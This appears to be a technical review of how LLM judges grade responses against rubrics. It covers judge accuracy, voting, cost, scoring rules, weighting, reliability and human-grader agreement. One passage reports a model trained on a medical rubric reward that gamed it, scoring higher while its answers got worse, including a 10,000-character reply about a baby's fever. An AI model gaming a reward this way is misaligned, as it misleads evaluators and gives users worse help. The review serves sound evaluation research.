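Two benchmarks measure the accuracy of a grader's individual verdicts. RubricEval, by Pan and colleagues, has 3,486 cases from instruction-following tasks, each with an instruction, a response and one criterion. RuVerBench, from *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026), has 1,615 cases from research reports and 843 from the logs of coding agents. The table gives balanced accuracy.

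| Cases | Best judge | Second-best judge | Human annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubricEval, easy | Qwen3-235B, 89.9% | gpt-oss-120b, 89.6% | – |
| RubricEval, hard | o3, 84.8% | Gemini 3 Pro, 83.0% | – |
| RuVerBench, research reports | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 94.7% | Kimi K2.6, 92.2% | 94.5% |
| RuVerBench, coding logs | GPT-5.4, 89.4% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 86.5% | 90.5% |

On RuVerBench, the best judges are about as accurate as the human annotators. Two groups of people labeled every case independently and agreed on 90.4%, and the researchers then settled the disagreements. Human accuracy is the average of the two groups' accuracy against these final labels. This gives people an advantage because the labels began as their own verdicts. Peng and colleagues ran the leading judges in April and May 2026, and stronger models have come out since. But they had removed criteria that were ambiguous, subjective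 or combined several conditions, so judges may do worse on an ordinary rubric.

RubricEval's scores are harder to interpret because its labels come from language models. Four judges first graded whole checklists, and Pan and colleagues discarded every criterion on which all four agreed. The judges then graded the remaining criteria one at a time, and those with unanimous verdicts became the easy cases. For the rest, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 read the judges' reasons and gave their own verdicts. Cases where these two agreed formed the hard set. This means o3 helped label the test on which it came first. People agreed with 85.0% of a sample of the labels, so differences between the top judges may be due to labeling errors.

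On the hard set, GPT-4o, which many instruction-following benchmarks have used as their judge, scored 56.0%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55.7%, barely better than the lazy grader. These scores are for disputed criteria, and most criteria in a typical rubric are easier.

Both benchmarks also show the effect of grading several criteria in one call. On a sample of RubricEval, GPT-4.1 scored 82.2% when it graded each criterion in a separate call and 70.4% when it graded whole checklists at once. The choice of cases exaggerates this gap, because Pan and colleagues kept only criteria on which judges had disagreed while grading whole checklists. RuVerBench doesn't have this bias. On its research reports, grading two to four criteria per call changed the tested judges' scores by between −6.5 and +2.3 points. On coding logs, every judge did worse with four or five criteria per call, and most lost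 more than 15 points.

Length probably explains the difference. A research report in RuVerBench averages 7,100 tokens (words or parts of words), while a coding log averages 49,400, with the evidence scattered across commands, failures and repairs. The exact losses are uncertain because Peng and colleagues ran this test on only a fifth of the cases. If that sample has the same mix of labels as the whole benchmark, it contains only about 29 "not met" coding cases, spread over four categories. Changing the verdict on one of those cases could move a judge's score by nearly two points. One judge, GPT-OSS-120B, lost 9.5 points with two criteria per call but gained 6.6 with three.

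### Partial fulfilment

Peng and colleagues read through the leading judges' mistakes and found two main kinds. Sometimes a judge accepted partial evidence as sufficient. For example, Qwen3.5-27B passed a table row that was missing some of the fields the criterion required. At other times, a judge added its own requirement. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 failed an answer that described GitHub's filter for matching public code because the answer didn't explicitly call the filter a necessary safeguard.

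No judge was strict everywhere. GPT-5.4 was strict on coding logs but lenient on research reports, and Claude Opus 4.7 was the reverse. Changing the prompt also affected judges differently. Telling them to pass a criterion only if it was explicitly and completely met raised Qwen3.5-27B's score on coding logs by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2.

A grading procedure can also be designed to make the judge strict. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) used rubrics to grade research plans written by language models. For each criterion, the judge checked the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines, such as being specific, well justified and cost-efficient, and listed any that it violated. The plan met the criterion only if the list was empty. A plan with an independent 90% chance of satisfying each guideline would satisfy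 all seven only 48% of the time.

Machine-learning experts who graded the same kind of plan were more lenient. They tended to accept a criterion if the plan addressed it even imperfectly, and they marked 73.8% of criteria as satisfied for the original model and 79.8% for the trained one. When three frontier models graded with the experts' guidelines, their majority judgment had a kappa of only 0.297 with the experts' consensus. The seven-guideline rule therefore can't be the only reason models and people disagree, but kappa doesn't show which side was stricter.

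Judges can also be more lenient than people about partial fulfilment. On a chemistry criterion for whether a student "partially explains" how potential energy relates to ionization energy, Gemini 3 Flash matched the human verdict on only 5 of 32 answers, mostly because it gave credit where the human grader hadn't. Rao and Callison-Burch regard this as a known difficulty with partial credit, but grading each criterion in a separate call may have caused it. The rubric has another criterion for a full explanation, worth twice as much, and the highest student score equals the total without the partial criterion, so the human graders seem to have awarded one or the other. A judge given only the "partially explains" criterion lacks this context and could reasonably give credit for a full explanation too.

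This is an argument against always separating criteria. An author who wants separate calls should write "explains the relationship partially but not fully".

### Voting over runs and judges

A judge's verdict on a borderline criterion can change from run to run, so an evaluator may run the judge several times and take the majority verdict. If the runs are independent and each is correct with probability *p*, the majority of three is correct with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*). Voting therefore reduces random errors, raising an accuracy of 0.80 to 0.90, but it makes systematic errors more likely, lowering an accuracy of 0.30 to 0.22.

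Peng and colleagues found that most of the benefit of voting comes from the first three to five votes. On coding logs, DeepSeek V4 Flash gained 3.3 points with three votes, 4.3 with five and 4.0 with nine. On research reports, no judge gained more than 1.2 points. GPT-OSS-120B lost 3.6 points on coding logs with nine votes. It was usually wrong on about a fifth of the criteria, and voting removed the occasional correct verdicts it gave on them.

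A vote among different models might correct their systematic errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 mostly made different mistakes, with an average overlap of 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding logs. If three judges were each right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right 97% of the time. However, Peng and colleagues took votes only over repeated runs of the same model.

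A panel of graders needs members of similar ability. Rao and Callison-Burch graded their chatbot conversations with a panel of Gemini 3 Flash and two weaker models, GPT-5.4-nano and Llama 3.1 8B. The panel matched 57.1% of the labels, while Gemini alone matched 60.4% at a lower cost.

### What a call for each criterion costs

Suppose an evaluator has 500 responses, a rubric of 12 criteria for each, and three judges. Grading every criterion separately takes 500 × 12 × 3 = 18,000 calls, while one overall score from each judge takes 500 × 3 = 1,500. Grading all 12 criteria together also takes 1,500 calls, but the judgment on one criterion may affect the others. Grading them in groups of three takes 6,000 calls. If each judge votes five times on every criterion separately, the total rises to 90,000.

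Each call includes the whole response, so the amount of text processed depends on the response's length as well as the number of calls. For a 7,100-token research report, 36 calls process about 256,000 tokens of report, compared with 21,300 for three overall scores. For a 49,400-token coding log, the figures are about 1.8 million and 148,000. Caching, which reuses the processing of repeated text, can reduce the computation.

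Separate calls are affordable for most one-off evaluations. Rao and Callison-Burch paid $130 for 5,586 separate verdicts on research reports, at about 4 cents per verdict with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.7 cents with Gemini 3 Flash. At those rates, 18,000 verdicts would cost about $720 with Sonnet or $120 with Gemini. The expense matters more when a judge provides rewards during training and has to grade new responses at every step.

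Judges can make fewer calls by grading criteria separately only where that is likely to matter, much as Pan and colleagues did when they labeled RubricEval. In the example, the three judges would first grade all 12 criteria for a response in one call each, which takes 1,500 calls across all responses. If they disagreed on a fifth of the 6,000 criteria, grading those 1,200 again separately would take 3,600 more calls, or 5,100 in total. This method doesn't recheck a criterion if all three judges make the same mistake on it in the first round.

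## How verdicts become a score

Once a grader has judged a response on every criterion, the evaluator needs a rule for combining the verdicts into a score. Two evaluators with identical verdicts can prefer different responses if they use different rules.

### Counting, points and dominance

The simplest rule counts the criteria that a model meets. For InFoBench, Qin and colleagues call the result the Decomposed Requirements Following Ratio, or DRFR:

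DRFR = requirements met across all instructions / requirements in all instructions

DRFR pools the requirements of all instructions, so instructions with more requirements count more. A model that meets all 3 requirements of one instruction and 4 of the 8 in another has a DRFR of 7/11, or 0.64, although its average score per instruction is 0.75. The hard set, about half of InFoBench's instructions, therefore makes up 69% of the score.

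HealthBench's criteria carry between −10 and 10 points. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) sets out how the benchmark scores each response:

score = points for all criteria met, including negative ones / total positive points

A response that does everything right scores 1, and one whose penalties outweigh its credits scores below 0. HealthBench then averages over conversations, weighting each equally regardless of how many criteria it has, and clips only the average to between 0 and 1. The training reward in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) instead clips the score of every response. If two responses score 0.8 and −0.4, their average is 0.2, but clipping each score first gives 0.4, because the harmful response then counts as 0, the same as a useless one. *Beyond Fluency* (2026), a benchmark of Saudi dialect and culture, keeps negative scores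 because a wrong answer padded with fabrications misleads the user.

The points formula also works with levels, by multiplying each criterion's points by the level reached. In an example from *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026), two criteria are worth 10 and 5 points and the top level is 4, so a response can earn at most 60. A response that reaches levels 4 and 2 earns 50, then loses 30 for level 3 on a −10 criterion. Its score is 20/60, or 33.3%.

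Pareto dominance compares responses without weighting the criteria. One response beats another only if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If each response is better on a different criterion, neither wins.

### The same verdicts, different winners

Suppose a user describes sudden chest pain and asks what to do. Response A tells the user to call an ambulance but uses dense medical language and asks no questions. Response B asks sensible questions in plain words but never mentions an ambulance.

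| Criterion | Points | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call an ambulance now | 9 | Met | Not met |
| Asks about other symptoms | 4 | Not met | Met |
| Uses plain language | 3 | Not met | Met |
| Tells the user to wait until morning | −6 | Not met | Not met |

The positive points total 16, so A scores 9/16, or 0.56, and B scores 7/16, or 0.44. If every criterion counts equally and avoiding the failing counts as a success, B leads with 3 out of 4 (0.75) to A's 2 out of 4 (0.50). Each response does better than the other on at least one criterion.

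A wins only because the ambulance criterion is worth more than the other two good behaviours combined, which total 7 points. If a physician had given it 6 points, B would have won by 0.54 to 0.46. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* that a rubric that lists criteria without specifying how to trade them off doesn't determine a winner in such cases, and that an evaluator who names one should state the added assumption.

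One response dominates another if it does at least as well on every criterion and better on at least one. Naming a winner only in those cases becomes impractical as rubrics grow, because dominance becomes rarer. If two responses each have an independent 50% chance of meeting each criterion, one dominates the other in 51% of cases with four criteria but only 11% with ten. Dominance is more common in human ratings, perhaps because people rate a response they like higher on everything. In HUMAINE, a dataset where people compared responses on four criteria and overall, Pan, Xia and colleagues found a dominant response in 78% of 30,425 comparisons. Where the rater had also picked an overall winner, dominance contradicted that choice only 0.9% of the time. Another 756 comparisons were settled by naming a winner when the same response came out ahead under all weights between 0.20 and 0.40, with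 3.9% contradicted.

An evaluator who shows an LLM judge the whole rubric and asks for a winner lets the judge decide how to trade off the criteria. The same researchers gave six open models the exact results on five criteria and told them not to name a winner when the criteria conflicted, and not to use weights or majority voting. The models still named one in 9% to 81% of 1,345 conflicts. Three models with reasoning turned on broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgments. But when the rubric didn't specify any trade-off, GPT-6.1-sol, a much stronger judge, named a winner in 176 of 400 conflicts and didn't state its assumption in 119 of them. Evaluators can avoid this by collecting the verdicts on each criterion and computing the score in code.

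### How much do weights matter?

Under equal weights, minor criteria can outvote an essential one, as they did in the chest pain example. To prevent this, Yang, Pan and colleagues (*Not All Criteria Matter*, 2026) have a language model compare every pair of criteria, in both orders, and pick the one more important for the prompt. They put the answers in a matrix and take its principal eigenvector, which gives weights whose ratios fit the comparisons as closely as possible. The table shows how often the resulting scores favoured the preferred response, with the same criteria and verdicts in all three columns.

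| Benchmark | Equal weights | Model assigns weights directly | Weights from pairwise comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 77.1% | 77.8% | 79.5% |
| ResearchQA | 58.3% | 58.9% | 61.2% |
| JudgeBench | 76.2% | 77.0% | 78.3% |
| RM-Bench, chat | 74.0% | 73.1% | 76.9% |
| RewardBench, Chat-Hard | 80.5% | 80.2% | 81.8% |
| RewardBench 2, Precise-IF | 72.0% | 72.3% | 76.2% |

Asking a model directly for weights changed accuracy by less than a point. Using pairwise comparisons instead added 1.3 to 4.2 points, but Yang and colleagues chose two of the method's settings separately for each benchmark, which may overstate the gain.

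Qian and colleagues also held the criteria and verdicts constant and varied only the rule for combining the verdicts. Their four rules were 72.2% to 73.2% accurate with one judge and 71.3% to 73.3% with another. Their baseline already weighted each criterion by importance from 1 to 5, so the experiment compares refinements of weighting and doesn't test equal weights. The two studies are compatible. Some weighting helps a little, but the exact scheme seems to matter less than the quality of the criteria, since human-written criteria improved accuracy on RubricBench by more than 20 points.

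Expert weights aren't fully reliable either. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) compared the weights in 48 human-written rubrics with a panel's ratings of how necessary each criterion was. The average correlation was only 0.195. In 10 rubrics it was negative, meaning the experts tended to give more points to criteria the panel rated less necessary.

Importance weights also don't fix the double counting that overlapping criteria cause. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) therefore gives less weight to criteria whose verdicts rise and fall together. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, this raised accuracy by 0.9 to 2.7 points over equal weights. The method treats criteria that measure separate virtues as if they repeated each other when good responses usually share those virtues.

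### When one failure should be decisive

In any weighted sum, enough minor merits can offset a serious omission. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) prevents this with a gate that sets the score to zero if the response fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. If the ambulance criterion were essential, response B would score 0 no matter how good its questions were.

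Compensation is most harmful when developers train a model on the score, because training rewards whatever earns points most easily. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics scored as a weighted sum. Its HealthBench score under the conversation-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on the physicians' consensus criteria, which the training didn't use, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model answered the message "My baby has a fever" with more than 10,000 characters and failed both consensus criteria.

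Grouping the same criteria, and awarding a group's points only if the response met every criterion in it, recovered about a third of the loss. A fuller version also rewrote each group to name a failure that voids it. This version scored 36.8, still well below the untrained model. An LLM judge, not clinicians, gave all of these scores.

Strict rules make responses harder to tell apart. Under a gate, a response that misses one essential criterion and one that misses five both score 0. Counting criteria equally has a similar drawback, because ten criteria allow only 11 scores. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) notes that such counts produce many ties.

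### Why many criteria can steady a score

A total over many criteria can be reliable even if each verdict is noisy. Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between responses. Suppose this share is ρ for each criterion and the rest is independent error. When an evaluator adds up K criteria, the real differences reinforce each other, so their variance grows with K². The errors partly cancel, so theirs grows only with K. The reliability of the total is therefore K²ρ / (K²ρ + K(1 − ρ)), which simplifies to the Spearman-Brown formula:

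ρ_K = Kρ / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

If one criterion has a reliability of 0.3, ten together have a reliability of 3 / 3.7, or about 0.81. Five would give 0.68 and twenty 0.90, so each added criterion helps less than the last.

The formula fails when criteria share their errors. If half of the error in each verdict is common to all ten criteria, for example because the judge favors long answers, that half never cancels and the reliability of the total is only 0.44. An evaluator who estimates ρ from the correlations between criteria would get 0.65, because shared error raises those correlations just as shared quality does, and the formula would then give a reliability of 0.95.

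Overlapping criteria have the same effect, since a judge that misreads one criterion will probably misread another that is nearly the same. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), scores on five criteria had an average correlation of about 0.60, which would give a reliability of 0.88. The researchers conclude that the five criteria probably measure two or three underlying qualities.

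Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, tested how much can be learned about the judge from such a coefficient. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded 180 short science answers against ten-item checklists and got 4.7% of the verdicts wrong. KR-20, a standard coefficient of internal consistency for yes-or-no items, was 0.522 for Haiku's verdicts and 0.523 for a fully correct set of verdicts. The Spearman-Brown formula gives almost the same value, 0.52, from the average correlation of 0.098 between items.

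The near-tie is partly luck. Independent errors at the same rates would have lowered the coefficient to about 0.47, but Haiku's errors clustered, which kept it higher. In simulations with a fixed error rate, Zhu raised the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68 just by making the answers differ more in quality. A high or low coefficient may therefore reflect how much the responses vary, and doesn't show how accurate the judge is.

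Adding judges instead of criteria has the same problem. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) applies the Spearman-Brown formula to a panel of five judges but treats the result as an upper bound. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. On items where all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. The task didn't involve rubric verdicts, but Kohli got a similar figure, 2.0 votes, when the judges compared pairs of chatbot responses.

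### Item response theory

The Spearman-Brown formula treats all criteria as interchangeable. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, describes how criteria differ. An exam question so easy that nearly everyone answers it correctly, or so hard that everyone fails it, doesn't help an examiner find the best students.

The theory places responses and criteria on one scale. In its two-parameter version, a response of quality θ meets a criterion with probability

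P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the criterion's difficulty, the quality at which a response has a 50% chance of meeting it. The discrimination, a, is how sharply that chance rises with quality. Weak and strong responses meet a criterion with low discrimination almost equally often.

The information a verdict gives about quality is a²P(1 − P), which is greatest when P is one half. Information adds up across criteria, and the standard error of the estimated quality is 1 divided by the square root of the total. With a = 1, a criterion whose difficulty matches the response's quality gives 0.25, so sixteen give a total of 4 and a standard error of 0.5. If the criteria are three units too easy, each gives only 0.045, and an evaluator needs 89 for the same precision.

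*Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) estimated these values for five criteria that an LLM judge applied to documents found by a search engine. The last two columns are calculated for a document of quality 0.71, which has an even chance of answering the query directly.

| Criterion | Difficulty | Discrimination | Chance of "met" | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
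| Is on the topic | −2.57 | 1.17 | 98% | 0.03 |
| Has useful, specific information | −2.00 | 1.05 | 95% | 0.06 |
| Discusses the particular thing asked about | −0.25 | 0.94 | 71% | 0.18 |
| Answers the question directly | 0.71 | 1.16 | 50% | 0.34 |
| Treats the topic in depth | 4.12 | 0.69 | 9% | 0.04 |

For such a document, the verdict on the direct-answer criterion carries about twelve times as much information as the verdict on the topic criterion. For a much worse document, the topic criterion would be more useful.

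The model assumes that a single underlying quality explains the verdicts. Among responses of equal quality, the verdict on one criterion should therefore not help predict the verdict on another. Schmidt and colleagues found that the average correlation between criteria fell from 0.60 to 0.12 after accounting for quality. The assumption is less plausible for a rubric that mixes accuracy, tone and length, or that contains near-duplicate criteria.

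Instance-specific rubrics pose another problem, because estimating a criterion's difficulty takes many responses to the same prompt. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, trained a network to predict difficulty from the prompt and the criterion's wording. The correlation between predicted and actual difficulty was only 0.38 to 0.48.

An important criterion can carry little information. In the chest pain example, hardly any modern model would tell the user to wait until morning, so that criterion carries little information, but a response that does so could kill someone. Yazdani and colleagues show that, under the formula above, estimated quality ranks responses in the same order as a weighted sum in which each criterion's weight is its discrimination. Replacing expert points with these weights therefore turns the score into an estimate of general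 quality, which a rare but dangerous failing may barely affect.

### CalibratedRubric: which criteria to keep

Item response theory can also help shorten a rubric. *CalibratedRubric* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) first removes criteria on which LLM judges disagree too often, then selects the most informative of the rest.

The filter is an alternative to unanimity. An earlier method for grading financial reports kept a criterion only if all the judges agreed with one another on every system's response. Suppose three judges each make independent mistakes on 5% of verdicts. The probability that all three are right or all three are wrong about one response is 0.95³ + 0.05³, or 0.8575. The probability that they agree on the responses of all ten systems is 0.8575¹⁰, or about 0.21. Unanimity would therefore discard about 79% of sound criteria with ten systems and about 95% with twenty.

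Chen and colleagues found a similar decline in practice. Among 843 criteria for financial reports, the judges were unanimous on 80% with one system and 27% with ten. Some of the lost criteria were surely ambiguous, so the drop doesn't directly measure how many sound criteria a unanimity requirement removes. Judges that share errors would agree more often than the formula predicts, but they would all be wrong about some of the criteria that survived.

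The replacement filter estimates how often judges agree on a criterion:

estimated agreement = (1 + responses on which all judges agree) / (2 + responses graded)

The added 1 and 2 pull the estimate towards one half when there are few responses. At the paper's strictest threshold, 0.80, a criterion with agreement on nine of ten responses passes (10/12, or 0.83), and one with agreement on eight fails (9/12, or 0.75). Under the same assumptions as before, about 57% of sound criteria would pass, compared with 21% if agreement were required on all ten responses. The filter needs at least three judges to be informative.

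On JudgmentBench, a legal benchmark with human verdicts, the filter raised kappa between the judges' majority verdict and the human one from 0.604 to 0.743. It did this by removing criteria on which the judges disagreed, which tend to be the hard ones, not by making the judges more accurate. A lawyer may still need some of the removed criteria, and the results table doesn't show how many legal criteria remained. The filter also can't detect a bias the judges share. Judges marked 56% to 63% of the legal criteria as met, while people marked 47%. Across individual criteria, the judges' estimated agreement with one another had a correlation of only 0.127 with their agreement with people.

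Chen and colleagues build an even shorter rubric by adding criteria one at a time, each time picking the one that most increases the average of log(1 + information) over the range of quality. The logarithm gives more weight to information in parts of the range that the rubric covers poorly. Where the rubric has no information yet, a criterion that provides 0.25 units of information adds 0.22 to the logarithm. Where it already has 1 unit, the same criterion adds 0.12. This procedure is "greedy" because it never reconsiders a choice, but a theorem guarantees that it reaches at least 63% of the best possible average.

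For financial tasks that support a decision, 49 criteria chosen this way ranked 15 systems as consistently as 131 random criteria, with both sets reaching a rank correlation of 0.95 with the ranking from a separate half of the criteria. For tasks that required reasoning from evidence, 28 chosen criteria matched 51 random ones. Simply taking the criteria with the most information worked nearly as well, so most of the gain comes from avoiding uninformative criteria. In five of the six datasets, a simpler model in which all criteria have the same discrimination did better on the statistical tests, so the data provide little evidence about which criteria discriminate best.

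The saving applies only to systems added later, because the judges must first grade existing systems on every criterion to estimate the difficulties. The reference ranking also comes from the same judges, so 49 criteria can be enough to reproduce their mistakes as well as their correct verdicts.

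## Do graders agree with each other more under finer rubrics?

Few studies have tested directly whether finer rubrics increase agreement, which requires comparable graders to score the same responses under a coarse rubric and a fine one. Most report agreement under a single rubric, as Ye and colleagues did for FLASK's labelers. High agreement can then come from the rubric, from responses that are easy to tell apart, or from graders' similar training. The largest dataset, of physicians' verdicts on HealthBench, has this limitation. The studies that vary the grading method are smaller, and their results are mixed.

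### Teachers and essay markers

Teachers often disagree about marks. Jönsson and Balan (2018), in *Analytic or Holistic*, describe a 1912 study in which 142 English teachers marked the same work on a 100-point scale. The marks ranged from 60 to 97 on one task and from 50 to 97 on another. In a similar study nearly a century later, marks from teachers with special training in assessing writing still ranged from 50 to 93. Individual teachers are also inconsistent. In 1930, 61 teachers marked history and geography assignments twice, 11 weeks apart, and on most assignments only about a quarter of them gave the same mark both times.

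Reviews of educational research suggest that rubrics help, within limits. According to *What Is a Rubric?*, Jonsson and Svingby concluded in 2007 that rubrics can make scoring more reliable, especially if they are analytic and topic-specific and come with sample answers or training for the graders. This is the main support from education for finer rubrics, since analytic rubrics split the score and topic-specific ones tie the criteria to the task. But the conclusion covers several features together, so it doesn't show how much each one contributes. Jönsson and Balan add that most of the assessments in the 2007 review fell short of acceptable reliability even with rubrics. Reddy and Andrade (2010), in *A review of rubric use in higher education*, found that rubrics tend to give graders a relatively common interpretation of students' work, but called for more rigorous research.

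Jönsson and Balan randomly assigned 24 teachers to two ways of grading the English of four 12-year-olds. In the analytic group, 13 teachers received four writing assignments per student over a semester, graded each one, and then gave each student an overall grade. In the holistic group, 11 teachers received all 16 texts at once and gave only overall grades. Teachers agreed on 66% of overall grades in the analytic group (kappa 0.60) and 46% in the holistic group (kappa 0.41).

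The difference is large, but "analytic" here means grading each assignment separately, not each criterion, so the experiment tests dividing up the students' work rather than the rubric. The analytic group also returned to the students' writing several times over a semester, which may have helped. With only four students, one unusual student could have changed the result considerably.

*Assessor experience, not rubric type, determines grading reliability in biosciences coursework* (Chamberlain, Francis and Herrick, 2026) found less benefit for undergraduate essays. Two assessors gave each essay both a holistic and an analytic score, using holistic guidance for 212 essays and analytic guidance for 62. The two kinds of score didn't differ significantly, but experienced assessors came closer to the final grade than less experienced ones.

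The title overstates what this comparison shows. Two scoring methods can produce the same average score even if assessors agree more under one. An assessor who gives an essay both scores will probably also keep them consistent, which hides any difference between the methods. The result is still a useful caution that training and experience may matter more than the rubric's format.

Grading each criterion separately doesn't guarantee consistency. In *How Consistent Are Humans When Grading Programming Assignments?* (2024), people used a shared rubric to grade students' programs for correctness, elegance, readability and documentation, and weren't told that one program appeared twice. Of the 22 participants who didn't notice the duplicate, only one gave it the same four grades both times. This is a strict test. If each grade had an independent 50% chance of matching, only about one participant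 in 16 would have matched on all four.

### Physicians' verdicts on HealthBench

In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed a much larger sample of 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians. For each verdict, a physician judged one response in one conversation against one criterion. They call each combination of conversation, response and criterion a case. Of the 29,511 cases, 94.1% have exactly two graders.

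The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They marked 77% of criteria as met, so two physicians giving independent verdicts at that rate would disagree 35% of the time. The observed disagreement therefore gives a kappa of roughly 0.36, which is only "fair" on the Landis and Koch scale.

These figures cover only HealthBench's 34 shared criteria, not the ones physicians wrote for single conversations, so they can't show whether instance-specific criteria produce more agreement. Criteria written for one conversation can be more precise, but the shared ones went through a stricter check.

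Borgohain and Mariathas fitted a statistical model that divides the variation in verdicts into three parts.

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Which physician gave the verdict | 2.4% |
| Which criterion the physician applied | 15.8% |
| The remainder, which the researchers attribute to the single case | 81.8% |

The physician's share is small because most physicians were about equally strict. When the researchers removed the votes of seven physicians with unusual verdict patterns, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points. Replacing strict graders or adjusting their scores would therefore hardly reduce disagreement. Physicians who are equally strict on average can still disagree about many individual responses.

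The remaining 81.8% includes real differences between responses, because Borgohain and Mariathas's model has no separate term for the case. They nevertheless treat all of it as noise in physicians' judgments of particular cases. If one response advises a patient to go to hospital and another doesn't, that difference counts towards the 81.8% even if two physicians agree on both verdicts.

The disagreement rate can be used to roughly separate disagreement between physicians from differences between responses. If "met" counts as 1 and "not met" as 0, two verdicts on a case have a variance of 0.5 when they differ and 0 when they match. Disagreement on 22.5% of cases therefore gives an average variance of about 0.11. The total variance is 0.18, so disagreement makes up about 60% of it. That leaves a little over 20 of the 81.8 percentage points for differences between responses that physicians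 agree on.

### How much does the criterion affect disagreement?

A criterion can be easy to meet without being easy to judge, so Borgohain and Mariathas also analyzed whether physicians disagreed on a case, not just whether they marked the criterion as met. Differences between criteria explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in disagreement, depending on the method.

Even a small share of the variation can matter to someone writing a rubric, because useful predictors explain little of the variation in a yes-or-no outcome. One of the estimates, 3.9%, implies that disagreement rates vary between criteria with a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points around an average of 23%. Physicians would then disagree on roughly 15% of cases for a fairly clear criterion and 31% for a fairly unclear one.

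Wording may account for some of the disagreement. Physicians disagreed slightly more on criteria with a larger share of normative content, which calls for a value judgment rather than a check of facts or procedure. The effect explained only 1.2% of the variation. The measure of normative content is also unreliable, because three language models classified the criteria and the share they called normative ranged from 71% to 91%.

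Missing information had a clearer effect on disagreement. Physicians had separately labeled some prompts by the kind of uncertainty involved, so Borgohain and Mariathas could compare disagreement rates across 8,526 cases.

| Uncertainty in the prompt | Cases with disagreement |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical ambiguity | 13.4% |
| Missing context or unclear phrasing | 28.0% |

Missing context or unclear phrasing multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55, while genuine medical ambiguity had no detectable effect. For example, a parent might ask how much paracetamol to give a child without stating the child's weight, and the response might give a standard dose. One physician may accept the advice as safe, while another may think the response should have asked for the weight first. But if the medical evidence is divided, two physicians can easily agree that a response should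 say so.

This comparison is observational, and prompts with missing context may also have had criteria that are harder to judge. The analysis doesn't appear to adjust for this. If missing context does increase disagreement, an evaluator could reduce it by adding the details to the prompt. A finer rubric might also help by stating what the response should do when details are missing, such as asking for the child's weight.

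Some disagreement may come from physicians who would change their verdicts on another day. No physician graded the same case twice, so the data don't measure how often this happens. In a study of breast biopsies that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists repeated their first diagnosis only 53% of the time when they reviewed cases of atypia (abnormal but not cancerous cells) again. Borgohain and Mariathas never changed a rubric, so their conclusion that better rubrics alone won't raise the limit on agreement is too strong.

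### LLM judges on coding criteria

LLM judges can agree far more than these physicians did. Raghavendra and colleagues compared 1,306 verdicts by Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 for *SWE Atlas*, and found a kappa of 0.74 to 0.84 between pairs of judges. Gemini and GPT agreed most.

A single judge was even more consistent with itself. Claude Opus 4.5 graded 30 answers to questions about codebases five times each, and all five verdicts matched on 99.2% of 510 criteria. The average kappa between runs was 0.98. On a separate set of 200 verdicts, three judges had kappas of 0.78 to 0.88 with human graders.

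None of these comparisons includes a coarser rubric, so features of the benchmark other than its atomic criteria could explain the agreement. It is easier to check whether a program still contains an old function than whether health advice is adequate. The judges' prompt also resolves some ambiguities in advance. For example, if a criterion lists several examples after "such as", a response needs to include only one of them. The kappas are also calculated from verdicts pooled across criteria, and pooling can inflate kappa.

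### Judges that share a rubric

*Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) argues that LLM judges often agree because they respond to the same surface features, such as formatting and a confident tone. The researchers had Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 score responses from 32 models to 100 writing tasks. The judges used the same five criteria for each task, taken from the WritingBench benchmark, and repeated the scoring at 11 randomness settings.

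When the researchers averaged each model's scores, the judges ranked the models almost identically, with a Spearman correlation of 0.99. The judges agreed less on individual responses from the same model, where the Pearson correlation between their scores was 0.72. An intraclass correlation that also counts differences in strictness as disagreement was 0.67.

Averaging explains most of what Song and colleagues call a paradox. If a judge's errors are independent from task to task, averaging over 100 tasks makes the typical error ten times smaller. The models were also easy to rank because their average scores ranged from 1.2 to 7.8 out of 10. The lower agreement on single responses matters when a developer uses the score of one response, for example as a reward in training.

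The judges also agreed less on responses from better models. Song and colleagues see this as evidence that judges rely on surface features when quality is high. A simpler explanation is that correlations fall when responses are similar in quality. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B fits this explanation better. It had both the lowest average score of the 32 models, 1.22, and the lowest agreement, 0.60. With an average that low, most of its responses must have been near the bottom of the scale.

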